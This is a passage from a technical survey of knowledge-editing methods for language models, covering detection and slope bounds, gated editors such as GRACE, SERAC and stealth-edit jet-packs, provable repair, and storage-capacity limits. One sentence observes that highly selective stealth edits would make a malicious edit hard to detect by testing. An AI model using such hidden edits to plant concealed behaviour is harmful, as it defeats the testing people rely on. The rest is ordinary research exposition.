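A similar argument gives a measurable lower bound on the error sum. Many gated editors apply an edit when the prompt's vector is within a set distance of the edited prompt's vector. When an unrelated prompt is closer to the edited prompt than a rephrasing is, any threshold that accepts the rephrasing also accepts the unrelated prompt. If this happens in a fraction *s* of cases, the error sum is at least *s*, even if the editor uses a separate threshold for each edit.

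Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) measured this fraction in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. The vector for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", because these vectors reflect shared words more than shared meaning. Their editor, PENME, trains a small network to map them into a space where rephrasings are close to the edit and unrelated prompts are far away. The last column below gives PENME's error sum on CounterFact after 2,000 edits.

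| Model | Unrelated prompt closer, original vectors | Unrelated prompt closer, after mapping | PENME's error sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 46% | 6.4% | 40.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 10% | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11% | 0% | 22.5% |

Mapping vectors to a new space can't increase the total variation distance between their distributions, because any region in the new space corresponds to a region in the old one. The original vectors must therefore already have contained the distinction, but plain distance made poor use of it. PENME makes better use of the same representation and is still subject to the detection bound.

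PENME's error sums are much higher than those in the middle column, partly because its thresholds have to be guessed. Rizwan and colleagues found that new rephrasings tend to be further from the edit than those seen in training, while new unrelated prompts tend to be closer. With 2,000 stored edits, a prompt may also trigger the wrong one. Raising the thresholds improved generalisation but gradually reduced locality.

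### What the detector would have to read

To escape the detection bound, a detector needs a representation that contains more of the relevant information. A later layer may help, because attention has brought in more information from other words. But in "France has its capital in", no layer at "France" can reflect the word "capital", which comes later, so the detector has to read a later token. Later layers are also not always better for detectors based on distance. Rizwan and colleagues measured how often unrelated prompts were closer to the edited prompt than rephrasings were. This happened least often in the early layers, excluding the very first, and more often in the middle ones.

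The system could also include the prompt twice in the input. The second "France" then comes after the first copy of the question, so its vector can reflect the word "capital". Alternatively, a separate model can read the full prompt and decide whether the edit applies. Either option adds computation to every query.

If each prompt clearly belongs to one group, a detector that reads the full text can in principle avoid all errors, so the detection bound is zero. The editor still has to learn where the boundary between the groups lies, and a single edited prompt provides little information about it. Chen and colleagues first trained IBKE on a broad set of real facts, then added 512 training examples from each of three other benchmarks, including CounterFact. On Qwen3-8B, CounterFact generalisation rose from 55.0% to 84.3% and locality from 77.5% to 93.8%. Since both scores rose, the earlier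 version was well short of the trade-off frontier.

An editor that has learned to tell rephrasings from unrelated prompts may not be able to do so on other kinds of prompt. On Llama-2 7B, PENME's error sum on zsRE was 4.7% when it was trained on the edits it would make. The sum rose to 49.2% when Rizwan and colleagues trained the mapping on CounterFact and then froze it.

An editor with a low error sum may still be inadequate in use. Chen and colleagues compare generalisation and locality to recall and precision, but precision also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns the edited fact, and the editor has a 1% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million queries, it applies the edit correctly to 99 and wrongly to 9,999. The false-alarm rate in use may be far lower than in tests on CounterFact's neighbours, because most real queries are much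 easier to tell apart from the edited prompt.

### A limit on gradual edits

Even a representation that separates the two groups perfectly is of little use if the edit changes too slowly from one input to the next. Let *c*(*x*) be the change that the edit makes to the output at representation *x*, with *c*(*k*ₑ) = δ at the edited prompt. Suppose its slope is at most *L*, meaning that |*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*| for any two inputs. By the triangle inequality, every input within distance *r* of the edited one satisfies

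$$|c(x)|\ \ge\ |\delta|-|c(k_e)-c(x)|\ \ge\ |\delta|-Lr .$$

The edit therefore needs a slope of at least |δ|/*r* to leave the output unchanged for an input at distance *r*. If the edit must change the output by at least *a* for a rephrasing and by at most *b* for an unrelated prompt, its slope must be at least (*a* − *b*) divided by the distance between the two prompts.

For a change Δ to a weight matrix, the smallest valid *L* is the most that Δ can stretch a vector of length 1. If the edited key has length 1, a full edit needs *L* to be at least |δ|. Another key of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the edited key is 0.45 away from it. When *L* equals |δ|, that key's value must change by at least 0.55|δ|, and leaving it unchanged would require an *L* of about 2.2|δ|. Keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct typically have a cosine similarity of 0.04, which puts them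 1.39 apart. At that distance, the bound doesn't require the other key's value to change when *L* equals |δ|. The slope bound therefore matters mainly for close neighbours.

A steeper edit avoids this bound. A gate with a hard threshold jumps from no change to the full change, so no finite *L* applies, but a small change of wording near the threshold can switch the edit on or off. A steeper gate doesn't avoid the detection bound, which holds even for regions with perfectly sharp edges.

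A representation that moves unrelated prompts farther from the edit can help with both bounds. Multiplying every vector by ten doesn't help, because distances become ten times larger but the slope of the same edit becomes ten times smaller.

### Two facts about one subject

When two prompts produce the same key, the distance between their keys is zero, so the detection bound is 100% and no slope is steep enough to separate the prompts. This problem arises in ROME and MEMIT whenever someone edits several facts about one subject, because both methods read the key at the end of the subject's name.

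CounterFact rarely tests this case because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 4.9 facts per subject and tried six editors on three models. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, did significantly worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. Fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that changes individual neurons performed similarly in both cases, though they were less successful overall.

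To find the cause, Duan and colleagues compared edit sequences whose first and last edits shared a subject with sequences where they didn't. The first edit survived much less often when the last one had the same subject. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two edits with the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. Scores for neighbouring facts and for fluency stayed about the same, so the usual locality tests would not reveal the damage.

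*MEMIT-Merge* measures the effect for edits made in one batch. With 100 facts about a single invented person, MEMIT succeeded on 27% to 38% of edits across four models, compared with 99% or 100% when every fact had a different subject. Even two such facts in a batch caused a sharp drop. Keys that are similar but not identical can also lower success. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, success fell steadily as the average distance between the keys in a batch decreased.

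Although the layer can return only one value for a shared key, the model can sometimes still give different answers to different prompts. MEMIT-Merge optimizes a single value to produce all the new answers for a subject. This can work because later layers combine the value with the rest of the prompt, which shows whether the question is about the person's job or country. For the batches of 100, it raised success to between 51% and 71%. At smaller batch sizes, its success rate stayed above 90% where MEMIT's had fallen to about 50%. One value can evidently produce the right answers for several facts about a subject, but this method often fails with 100.

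Protecting an unedited fact about the same subject is a similar problem, since the new value has to leave the answers to other questions as they were. (Some of those answers ought to change with the edit, which makes the boundary harder to draw.)

### Choosing a better change with MetaKE and KLOD

Editors can also reduce the damage by changing what they write, without improving recognition. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that MEMIT and AlphaEdit write only a fraction *s* of the planned change, which varies between facts. The quantity that determines this fraction (*q* for MEMIT) was 49 times larger at the 95th percentile than at the 5th on ZsRE, and 4 to 5 times larger on CounterFact.

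They prove that if an edit must write a change of at least *m* and leave at most τ of the plan unwritten, no plan works when

$$s<\frac{m}{m+\tau}.$$

The theorem doesn't show that a successful edit must damage other facts, because its second requirement is what Liu and colleagues call "editability", not locality. An editor that writes only half of any planned change can still make the full change by planning one twice as large. This breaks the second requirement only because half of the plan remains unwritten, which does no harm by itself. They also restrict the theorem to a local approximation that ignores most of the network's nonlinearity.

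MetaKE adjusts the planned value over 15 steps, at each step simulating the edit and then measuring the error on the new answer and the change on unrelated prompts. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B, MetaKE scored 98.0% on generalisation and 78.8% on locality, compared with 86.2% and 77.2% for AlphaEdit. The gain in generalisation is substantial, but the 1.6-point gain in locality is hard to distinguish from differences in set-up, because Fang and colleagues' own test of AlphaEdit, on the same model and number of edits, gave a locality of 67.9% rather than 77.2%. On GPT-2 XL the gain in locality was larger, from 66.1% to 72.6%.

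KLOD is the form of fine-tuning that stops raising the new answer's probability at a set level and penalises changes in the other tokens' relative probabilities. It trains only on the edited prompts, so it can't learn locality from unrelated ones. Its locality probably arises because a change that spreads to unrelated prompts does less damage if it mostly raises one answer's probability and keeps the others in the same order. When Jeong and colleagues removed the penalty, CounterFact locality on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 44.8% to 9.2%.

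The set probability acts as the dial for the trade-off:

| Editor, after 3,000 edits | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF, a close competitor | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| KLOD, probability 0.85 | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| KLOD, probability 1.0 | 62.4% | 19.5% |

KLOD beats the competitor on both scores at the highest setting, so its lower generalisation at 0.85 is due to the choice of setting. The trade-off remains within KLOD. On ZsRE, whose unrelated questions are easier to tell apart from the edits, locality was 86.5% after 3,000 edits and about 60% after 150,000.

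Jeong and colleagues say that KLOD reduces the loss of locality without eliminating it, that the best setting varies between models and datasets, and that single-token scores may miss wider changes in behaviour. Preserving unrelated answers also becomes much harder as the number of edits grows. If each edit independently changed 0.027% of unrelated answers, about 45% (roughly KLOD's locality on CounterFact) would remain unchanged after 3,000 edits.

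## Edits that act only on chosen inputs

If an editor can recognise the edited prompt reliably, it can leave everything else alone. The simplest such editor is a lookup table in front of the model. It compares each incoming prompt *x* with the edited prompt *x*ₑ, returns the new answer *y* if they match exactly, and otherwise passes the prompt to the unedited model *f*:

$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } x=x_e\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

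Edit success is 1, and locality is 1 for every set of other prompts. Both remain 1 after a million edits, as long as no two edits give different answers to the same prompt. So no theorem can show that edit success and locality conflict in every possible system. An impossibility proof has to restrict the class of editors or also require generalisation.

The table doesn't generalise at all. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a common workaround that fails when someone paraphrases the text or photographs the same object from another angle. A paraphrase such as "Who is the UK PM?" goes to the unedited model, which still answers "Theresa May".

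### A detector inside the network

A table outside the network arguably isn't an edit of the network. But in *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built nearly the same kind of table into one of the network's own layers, using one hidden unit per edit.

1. Run the prompt that needs correcting and record the vector τ that enters the chosen layer at the prompt's last token, scaled to length 1.
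2. Give the unit input weights that compute α(⟨*x*, τ⟩ − (1 − θ)) for any incoming vector *x* of length 1. This is the detector. It is positive only if the cosine similarity of *x* and τ is above 1 − θ.
3. Use gradient descent to find output weights for the unit that make the model write the corrected answer. This is the corrector.

Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005 and α to 10,000. The detector's value is then 50 at the edited prompt and −50 at a prompt with a similarity of 0.99. The layer's activation function turns large negative values into zero or nearly zero, so the corrector adds almost nothing for the second prompt.

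The unit can either replace the existing unit with the smallest input weights or go into a new block, called a jet-pack, that has one unit per edit. The jet-pack first subtracts the average vector of ordinary text, which spreads the remaining vectors more widely. Its activation function returns exactly zero for negative values, so a prompt that triggers no detector gets exactly the old output.

Because the unit is nonlinear, this construction avoids the limits on changes to a single weight matrix. It needs only a flat boundary between the edited key and the preserved ones. Such a boundary always exists for distinct vectors of length 1, because a vector's inner product with itself is 1 and its inner product with any other is smaller. With a small enough θ, the edit therefore leaves any finite list of other such vectors unaffected, however high the superposition ratio. The detector also reads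 the last token of the prompt rather than that of the subject's name, so it can distinguish "France has its capital in" from "France has as its president".

### Intrinsic dimension and the selectivity theorem

Sparing a finite list doesn't guarantee that the detector will ignore prompts nobody has listed. To bound the chance that it fires on one of these, Sutton and colleagues use a measure of how widely a layer's vectors spread. Let *x* and *y* be the vectors of two prompts drawn independently from a distribution *D*. The intrinsic dimension of *D* at threshold δ is

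$$n(D,\delta)=-1-\log_2 P\big(\langle x-y,\,y\rangle\ge\delta\big).$$

For vectors of length 1, the condition inside the brackets means the cosine similarity of *x* and *y* is at least 1 + δ, where δ is negative. The intrinsic dimension *n* is high when two random prompts rarely produce nearly the same vector. Each extra unit of *n* halves the probability that they do, and at *n* = 20 about one pair in two million is that close. With δ = 0, the constants in the definition make *n* equal to *d* for points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball.

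Their Theorem 2 states that for any fixed edited prompt and a threshold θ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{a random prompt triggers the edit})\le 2^{-(1+n)/2},\qquad n=n\big(D,\,2\theta(\theta-2)\big).$$

At *n* = 20, the bound is about 0.0007.

The proof uses the fact that the vectors that trigger the detector form a cap on the sphere, centred on τ. If two independent random prompts both trigger it, the angle between them is at most the cap's full width, so their cosine similarity is at least 1 + 2θ(θ − 2), which is 0.98 for θ = 0.005. By the definition of *n*, two random prompts are at least this similar with probability 2^(−(1+*n*)), so the probability that both trigger the detector is at most that. This probability is the square of the probability that one prompt triggers it, and taking the square root gives the theorem.

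The result applies to prompts drawn at random from *D*, and *n* depends on *D*. If all the prompts concern British prime ministers, their vectors cluster, *n* is low and the theorem's guarantee is weak. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the detection bound, which matters most for close neighbours of the edit. It also covers only one vector at a time, but a layer processes every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives the detector 1,000 chances to fire by mistake.

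### Thousands of detectors

By the union bound, the probability that a random prompt triggers at least one of *N* edits is at most the sum of the edits' separate probabilities. To keep that sum below 1% with 4,000 edits, each edit may fire on at most one prompt in 400,000. The theorem guarantees this rate only if *n* is at least 36.

Measured values of *n* are much lower. Sutton and colleagues report 16.7 for their jet-pack in layer 18 of GPT-J, and their published bounds imply about 20 for layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, both on Wikipedia text. For GPT-J, the theorem implies that each edit can affect at most 0.22% of prompts. Over 4,000 edits, these limits add up to more than 100%, so the theorem doesn't limit the total share of prompts affected.

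However, the theorem allows for the worst possible edited prompt. If the edited prompts come from the same distribution as the other prompts, the average probability that an edit fires by mistake is at most 2^(−(1+*n*)), without the square root. This follows directly from the definition, because the edited prompt and the other prompt are then two random draws. It roughly halves the required *n*.

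| Number of edits | *n* needed for any set of edits | *n* needed on average for random edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,000 | 36 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 19 |
| 50,000 | 44 | 21 |

All the figures are for a total false-trigger rate of 1%. The last column is close to what the models have. Doubling the number of edits raises the required intrinsic dimension by only 2 in the middle column and 1 in the last, so a small increase in intrinsic dimension allows many more edits.

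In tests of jet-packs with 1,000 and 4,000 CounterFact edits, Sutton and colleagues found very few false triggers and little interference between edits, except in the early layers of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, where *n* is low. They then made 10,000 edits at once and tested them on the remaining 10,877 prompts, counting a false trigger if any detector fired.

| Model | Edits that gave the corrected answer | Other prompts that triggered any edit | Theorem's limit for one edit |
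|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 100% | 0.06% | 0.48% |

All 10,000 detectors together fired less often than the theorem's upper limit for a single detector. The measured rate on Wikipedia text was zero for all three models. The success rates are somewhat inflated because Sutton and colleagues included only edits for which gradient descent had found a working correction.

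To address the worry about long texts, Sutton and colleagues also ran detectors for 1,000 edits on about 9,700 varied documents totalling 8 million tokens. The false-trigger rate was zero in Llama 3 8B and about 0.016% in a similar test of Mamba.

Edits that replace an existing unit do slightly more damage, since the model loses that unit. In GPT-J, accuracy on a small set of science questions fell from 48.9% to 48.4%, but just deleting the unit had the same effect. A single edit of this kind raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity on the original model's own text by 0.07%, compared with 3.6% for ROME. This is strong evidence that an edit can change a single fact with almost no effect on other behaviour, although the same selectivity would make a malicious edit hard to find by testing.

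### Stored keys with adjustable radii

GRACE applies the same idea with a table of stored vectors. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach the table to one layer and never change the model's weights. Each entry has a key *k*ᵢ, a replacement value *v*ᵢ and a radius εᵢ. For an incoming vector *h*, GRACE finds the nearest key and computes

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if } |h-k_i|<\varepsilon_i\\ f^{\,l}(h) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

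where *f*ˡ is the original layer. Hartvigsen and colleagues prove no theorem about locality, but a guarantee follows from the construction. If a prompt's vector lies outside the radius of its nearest key, the model computes exactly what it did before.

Sutton and colleagues point out that when all vectors have length 1, testing whether a vector lies within a set distance of a key is equivalent to testing which side of their flat boundary it falls on. Their θ of 0.005 corresponds to a radius of 0.1. The selectivity theorem therefore also covers a GRACE table whose vectors have length 1, though the intrinsic dimension of GRACE's vectors in GPT-J was only 13.9, compared with 16.7 after the jet-pack's centring.

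GRACE adjusts its radii as edits arrive. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to include it. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. This keeps the two regions from overlapping, but the old key's smaller radius may no longer cover an edit it was enlarged to include. The guarantee for unrelated prompts therefore doesn't extend to earlier edits.

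The guarantee is also less useful when the radii include unrelated inputs. After 1,392 edits to GPT-2 XL, perplexity on ordinary web text barely changed, from 15.98 to 15.84. But in a classifier of US Supreme Court documents, accuracy on documents of the original kind fell from 99% to 81% after 381 edits. The original weights were intact, so the loss must have come from documents whose vectors fell within a stored radius.

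### Repairing one region of a network

A stronger guarantee is possible for some small networks. A ReLU network uses only units that set negative numbers to zero, so its input space divides into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same units are active and the output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE, a method from Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), uses this structure to correct the region *A* around a faulty input.

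REASSURE adds a small patch network to the original network. One part of the patch equals 1 throughout *A* and falls to 0 just outside, at a slope set by a parameter γ. REASSURE uses linear programming to find the other part, a linear function that corrects the output in *A*. The patch combines the two parts so that the correction applies in full throughout *A* and disappears where the first part is 0.

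In one of Fu and Li's examples, the output of a network with two inputs must stay between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The patch subtracts half the sum of the inputs, which lowers the output to 1.7. It also corrects the output for all other faulty inputs in the same region.

They prove that REASSURE always finds a repair and that the repaired network always meets the specification in *A*. Their theorem on side effects states that if the slope γ is large enough:

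- the output is exactly the same as before in every linear region that doesn't touch *A*;
- every region that touches *A* and met the specification before the repair still meets it.

The second guarantee is weaker than the first, because outputs near the border can change as long as they stay within the specification. As with any gradual edit, a steeper slope narrows the strip around *A* where this happens. Fu and Li also prove that, again for a large enough γ, no other repair that is linear on *A* has a smaller maximum change.

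On a classifier of handwritten digits, REASSURE corrected 100 misclassified images in a test set of 10,000. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, the gain expected from those corrections alone. PRDNN, an earlier method that also guarantees the correction but not that its effects stay local, reduced accuracy to 96.1%. On a small network for aircraft collision avoidance, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions without introducing errors in any of the 79 correct regions tested.

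The full guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because transformers are not piecewise linear and a rephrased question is a different sequence of tokens rather than a nearby point in the same region. Even for large image networks, the linear program has so many constraints that solving it takes a lot of computation. Fu and Li therefore repaired a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, from one of its late layers. This protects distant vectors at that layer but not distant images. After 50 repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

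More recent work on provable repair extends to transformers but guarantees less about other inputs. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of the layer just before the output layer in transformers that classify text. It requires that, by a set margin, the correct class score highest on each faulty input and the old class still score highest on each input in a list to preserve. These inequalities are easier to satisfy than the conditions for a perfect linear edit because they let the layer's values change as long as the answers don't.

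WARP solves a linear approximation of the problem repeatedly and then checks the margins on the actual network. All the repaired and listed inputs came out right in tests on two models. Around each repaired input, Hsu and colleagues also prove that the answer stays the same for any vector within a distance of

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\text{margin}}{2L},$$

where *L* limits how fast the margin can change. This gives a form of generalisation, but the distance is between internal vectors, so it doesn't show which rephrasings are covered. Nor does WARP guarantee anything about unlisted inputs that the repair should leave alone.

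*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise proves that a change to the last layer makes a classifier treat all inputs in a neighbourhood alike, if the repair's optimisation problem has a solution. The theorem covers infinitely many inputs around each listed one, but it does not address whether the repair preserves other behaviour.

### Getting generalisation back

A detector that fires only above a similarity of 0.995 will probably miss most rephrasings. Sutton and colleagues wanted to correct single prompts, so they didn't measure generalisation. A lower threshold would catch more rephrasings, but at a similarity of 0.95 the theorem's upper limit on the rate of false triggers rises to about 10% or more in most layers. GRACE's initial radius involves the same trade-off. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments, larger radii improved answers to unseen rephrasings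 but also covered more unrelated inputs.

Like Chen and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found that GRACE didn't generalise at all. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the new answer to 3% of rephrased ZsRE questions both before and after editing. After single edits, it gave the new answer to only 31% of the edited prompts. The corrector can therefore fail as well, particularly when the model has to write its own answer instead of completing a given one.

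A better detector can recover much of the lost generalisation. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which leaves the original model untouched and stores edits as text. A trained classifier estimates whether a query falls within the scope of any stored edit. If so, a second, smaller model receives the query and the edit and produces the answer. Otherwise the original model answers. Adding edits one at a time gives the same system as adding them together.

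Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with a table that applies an edit whenever a query's vector is close enough to a stored vector. Each system held ten edits. The harder test included true-or-false questions about the new fact and unrelated questions with similar wording.

| Detector | Correct on queries in scope | Answers changed out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to stored vectors | 51.5% | 13.2% |
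| SERAC, separate vectors for query and edit | 92.1% | 2.9% |
| SERAC, query and edit read together | 98.3% | 0.9% |

Processing the edit and the query together improves both scores, because a single fixed vector for each text can lose the detail that distinguishes them. In a fact-checking test, an edit might mention 105,000 deaths and a query 111,000. Processing them together in that test reduced the share of unrelated answers altered by edits from 24.7% to 7.4%. But SERAC's classifier must be trained on many examples of edits and their scope, whereas GRACE needs only the edit itself.

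SERAC's experiments used at most 75 simultaneous edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports results for 15,000 sequential ZsRE edits to a Llama 3 model. MEMOIR and WISE both store edits in added parameters.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 87% | 78% | 98% |
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |

GRACE's 28% is much higher than in Ren and colleagues' test, possibly because the scoring gives credit for partly correct answers. MEMOIR generalises far better, with somewhat lower edit success and slightly lower locality. This is evidence that an editor can make thousands of edits that generalise fairly well and rarely affect unrelated questions. But the locality scores come from ZsRE's easy unrelated questions, so they are weak evidence of how edits affect close neighbours. Between 7,000 and 15,000 edits, MEMOIR's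 edit success also fell from 92% to 87%, and its generalisation from 85% to 78%.

The more edits a system stores, the harder it is to choose the right one, as Fang and colleagues note in *HoReN*. Benchmarks don't always test this. *LadderEdit* (2026) uses a benchmark with up to 50,000 sequential edits, but for methods that keep a separate module per edit, it pairs each test question with the edit that produced it. These methods' scores therefore measure how well the right edit works once selected, and apparently leave out selection mistakes.

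### Storage and extra work

Gated editors usually need more storage with each edit. A jet-pack in Llama 3 8B, whose layers pass on vectors with 4,096 components, needs 8,193 numbers per edit. Ten thousand edits add about 82 million numbers, or 1% of the model's size. SERAC's stored text needs only about 3 kilobytes per edit, plus a fixed amount of storage for its two extra models. In small networks, the added parameters can outnumber the original ones. REASSURE added an average of 66 parameters per repaired region to the collision-avoidance network, so 87 repairs would add about 5,700 parameters to a network of 3,000.

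Editors can reduce this cost by sharing or compressing entries. GRACE stored 1,000 ZsRE edits to a small T5 model under 137 keys, because one key can serve several edits with the same answer. When it replaced false sentences in GPT-2 XL's output, nearly every edit had a different answer, and 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys. LadderEdit stores most edits in compressed form and only the difficult ones in full. If a compressed edit takes *P*ᵣ parameters and a full one *P*_E, then *N* edits with *K* difficult ones take

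$$M=NP_r+K(P_E-P_r).$$

Compression reduces the cost per edit, but the total still grows in proportion to *N*.

Checking every query also takes time. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower on average. The slowdown barely changed as the table grew to roughly 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares a query with all the keys in parallel. SERAC's faster classifier added 5 milliseconds to an 87-millisecond query. The version that reads the query and a stored edit together is the most accurate detector, but its work grows fastest with the number of edits because it has to process the query once with each one. It increased the time from 7 to 19 milliseconds in the fact-checking test with ten edits.

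In return, gated edits are easy to undo. Deleting a GRACE entry removes its effect without touching the original weights, and an operator can inspect the table to see which edits it contains. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting the memory's growth by periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory. That would remove the storage and lookup overhead, but it would put the edits into shared weights, where the guarantee that unrecognised prompts keep their old answers no longer applies.

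## Limits on storage, memory and computation that bind every method

Every editing method has to store its edits, whether it uses weight updates, gates or lookup tables. If the editable parts of a system take up *B* bits, the system has at most 2^*B* states, and without random sampling each state gives one answer per prompt. This limit applies whatever formula the editor uses. Editors are also limited by what they can remember between edits and by how much computation it takes to find a good edit.

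### The counting bound

Suppose an operator wants to be able to set the answers to *T* questions independently, choosing each from *M* options. There are *M*^*T* possible sets of answers, and each needs a different state of the system, so

$$M^{T}\le 2^{B},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad T\le\frac{B}{\log_2 M}.$$

A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. Specifying one of about 131,000 options, roughly the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, takes 17 bits. The model can therefore hold at most 7.5 billion independent answers of this kind.

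Past this limit, the system can produce almost none of the possible sets of answers. The fraction it can produce is at most 2^*B*/*M*^*T*, and each further question divides that fraction by *M*. Accepting errors raises the limit only a little, by about 15% if 10% of the answers may be wrong.

Locality uses the same storage. If the system must also be able to keep the answers to *P* other questions, whatever those answers are, then *T* + *P* must stay within the limit. A table or gate avoids this only by adding bits to *B*.

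However, the bound limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, not how many times it can be edited. Replacing "Theresa May" with "Boris Johnson" changes the answer to a question the model already answered, so it needs no extra storage, and an operator could update the same fact a million times. The bound also assumes the answers are independent. A short rule for addition determines the answers to endless arithmetic problems, so a model can answer far more questions correctly than the bound allows for arbitrary facts.

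### How many bits a parameter holds in practice

Trained models store much less than 16 bits per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 0.94 billion answers of 17 bits each, minus the space taken up by whatever it must preserve.

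Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which contains no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. They trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure from a similar experiment with random labels. Across six model widths, the maximum amount memorised grew by about 0.78 bits per added parameter.

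| Basis | Bits per parameter | Answers of 17 bits in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All the bits of 16-bit weights | 16 | 7.5 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 1.7 billion |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 0.94 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.37 billion |

Only the first row is a proven limit. The others show what particular training runs achieved, and a better way of writing to the weights might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how much the training matters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model frozen, so it can be used to hold edits. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. The paper treats this as a lower bound because training was short and the measure ignores partly learned sequences. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured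 storage was zero for the largest dataset, because the adapter had learned the general statistics of the random text but hadn't memorised any one sequence well enough to count.

Storing real facts can take many more parameters than we would expect from these figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and others that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database.

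### The capacity of one matrix

For a single linear associative memory, there are proofs as well as measurements. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, use this memory as a minimal model of how language models recall facts. A separate theorem gives its exact capacity for random Gaussian keys and values, when the correct value only has to score higher than every other stored value. A *d* × *d* matrix can hold *n* associations with high probability as long as

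$$n\ln n<\frac{d^{2}}{2},$$

in the limit of large *d*. Above this threshold, no matrix can retrieve them all, however cleverly someone computes it from the data.

For *d* = 4,096, the threshold is about 630,000 associations. If the layer had to return arbitrary values exactly, it could hold only 4,096 independent ones. Requiring only that the correct value score highest raises the capacity about 150-fold. Each association picks one of *n* values, which takes log₂ *n* bits, so the threshold equals 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per parameter. This is close to the lowest measured figure in the table, but the two settings are too different for the agreement to mean much.

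The theorem shows that a memory can hold many times more facts than it has dimensions and still answer all of them correctly, so a high superposition ratio need not cause wrong answers. But it guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists for each set of facts. When the memory is near capacity, the matrix that suits the edited facts may differ greatly from the old one, and a small rank-one update may not be enough to produce it.

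### The orthogonality constraint

Real keys resemble each other more than random ones do. In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) argue that this makes it impossible to store facts reliably in shared weights. Their "orthogonality constraint" is that storage without interference requires orthogonal keys, but training places similar sentences close together. They conclude that no increase in model size or training data can overcome the interference, and that a system must store individual facts at separate addresses.

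Their analysis starts from a memory that adds up the facts one at a time:

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_ik_i^{\top},\qquad
Mk_j=v_j|k_j|^2+\sum_{i\ne j}v_i\,(k_i^{\top}k_j).$$

The first term on the right is the wanted value, and the sum is interference. They call the average cosine similarity between different keys the semantic density ρ, and expect interference to grow roughly in proportion to *N*ρ.

To test this, Zahn and colleagues used 384-dimensional vectors from a small sentence-embedding model to store facts of the form "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?", with a density of about 0.7. Their memory also faded older facts slightly each time they added a new one.

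| Facts stored | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 2 |
| 75 | 1.3% | 1 |

The last column multiplies the first two. The memory gets one or two answers right at every size, as expected if it gave nearly the same answer to every question. By the formula, if all keys have length 1 and a cosine similarity of ρ with each other, the output for key *j* is (1 − ρ)*v*ⱼ plus ρ times the sum of all the stored values. That sum is the same for every question and soon dominates the output, which could make the answers nearly identical.

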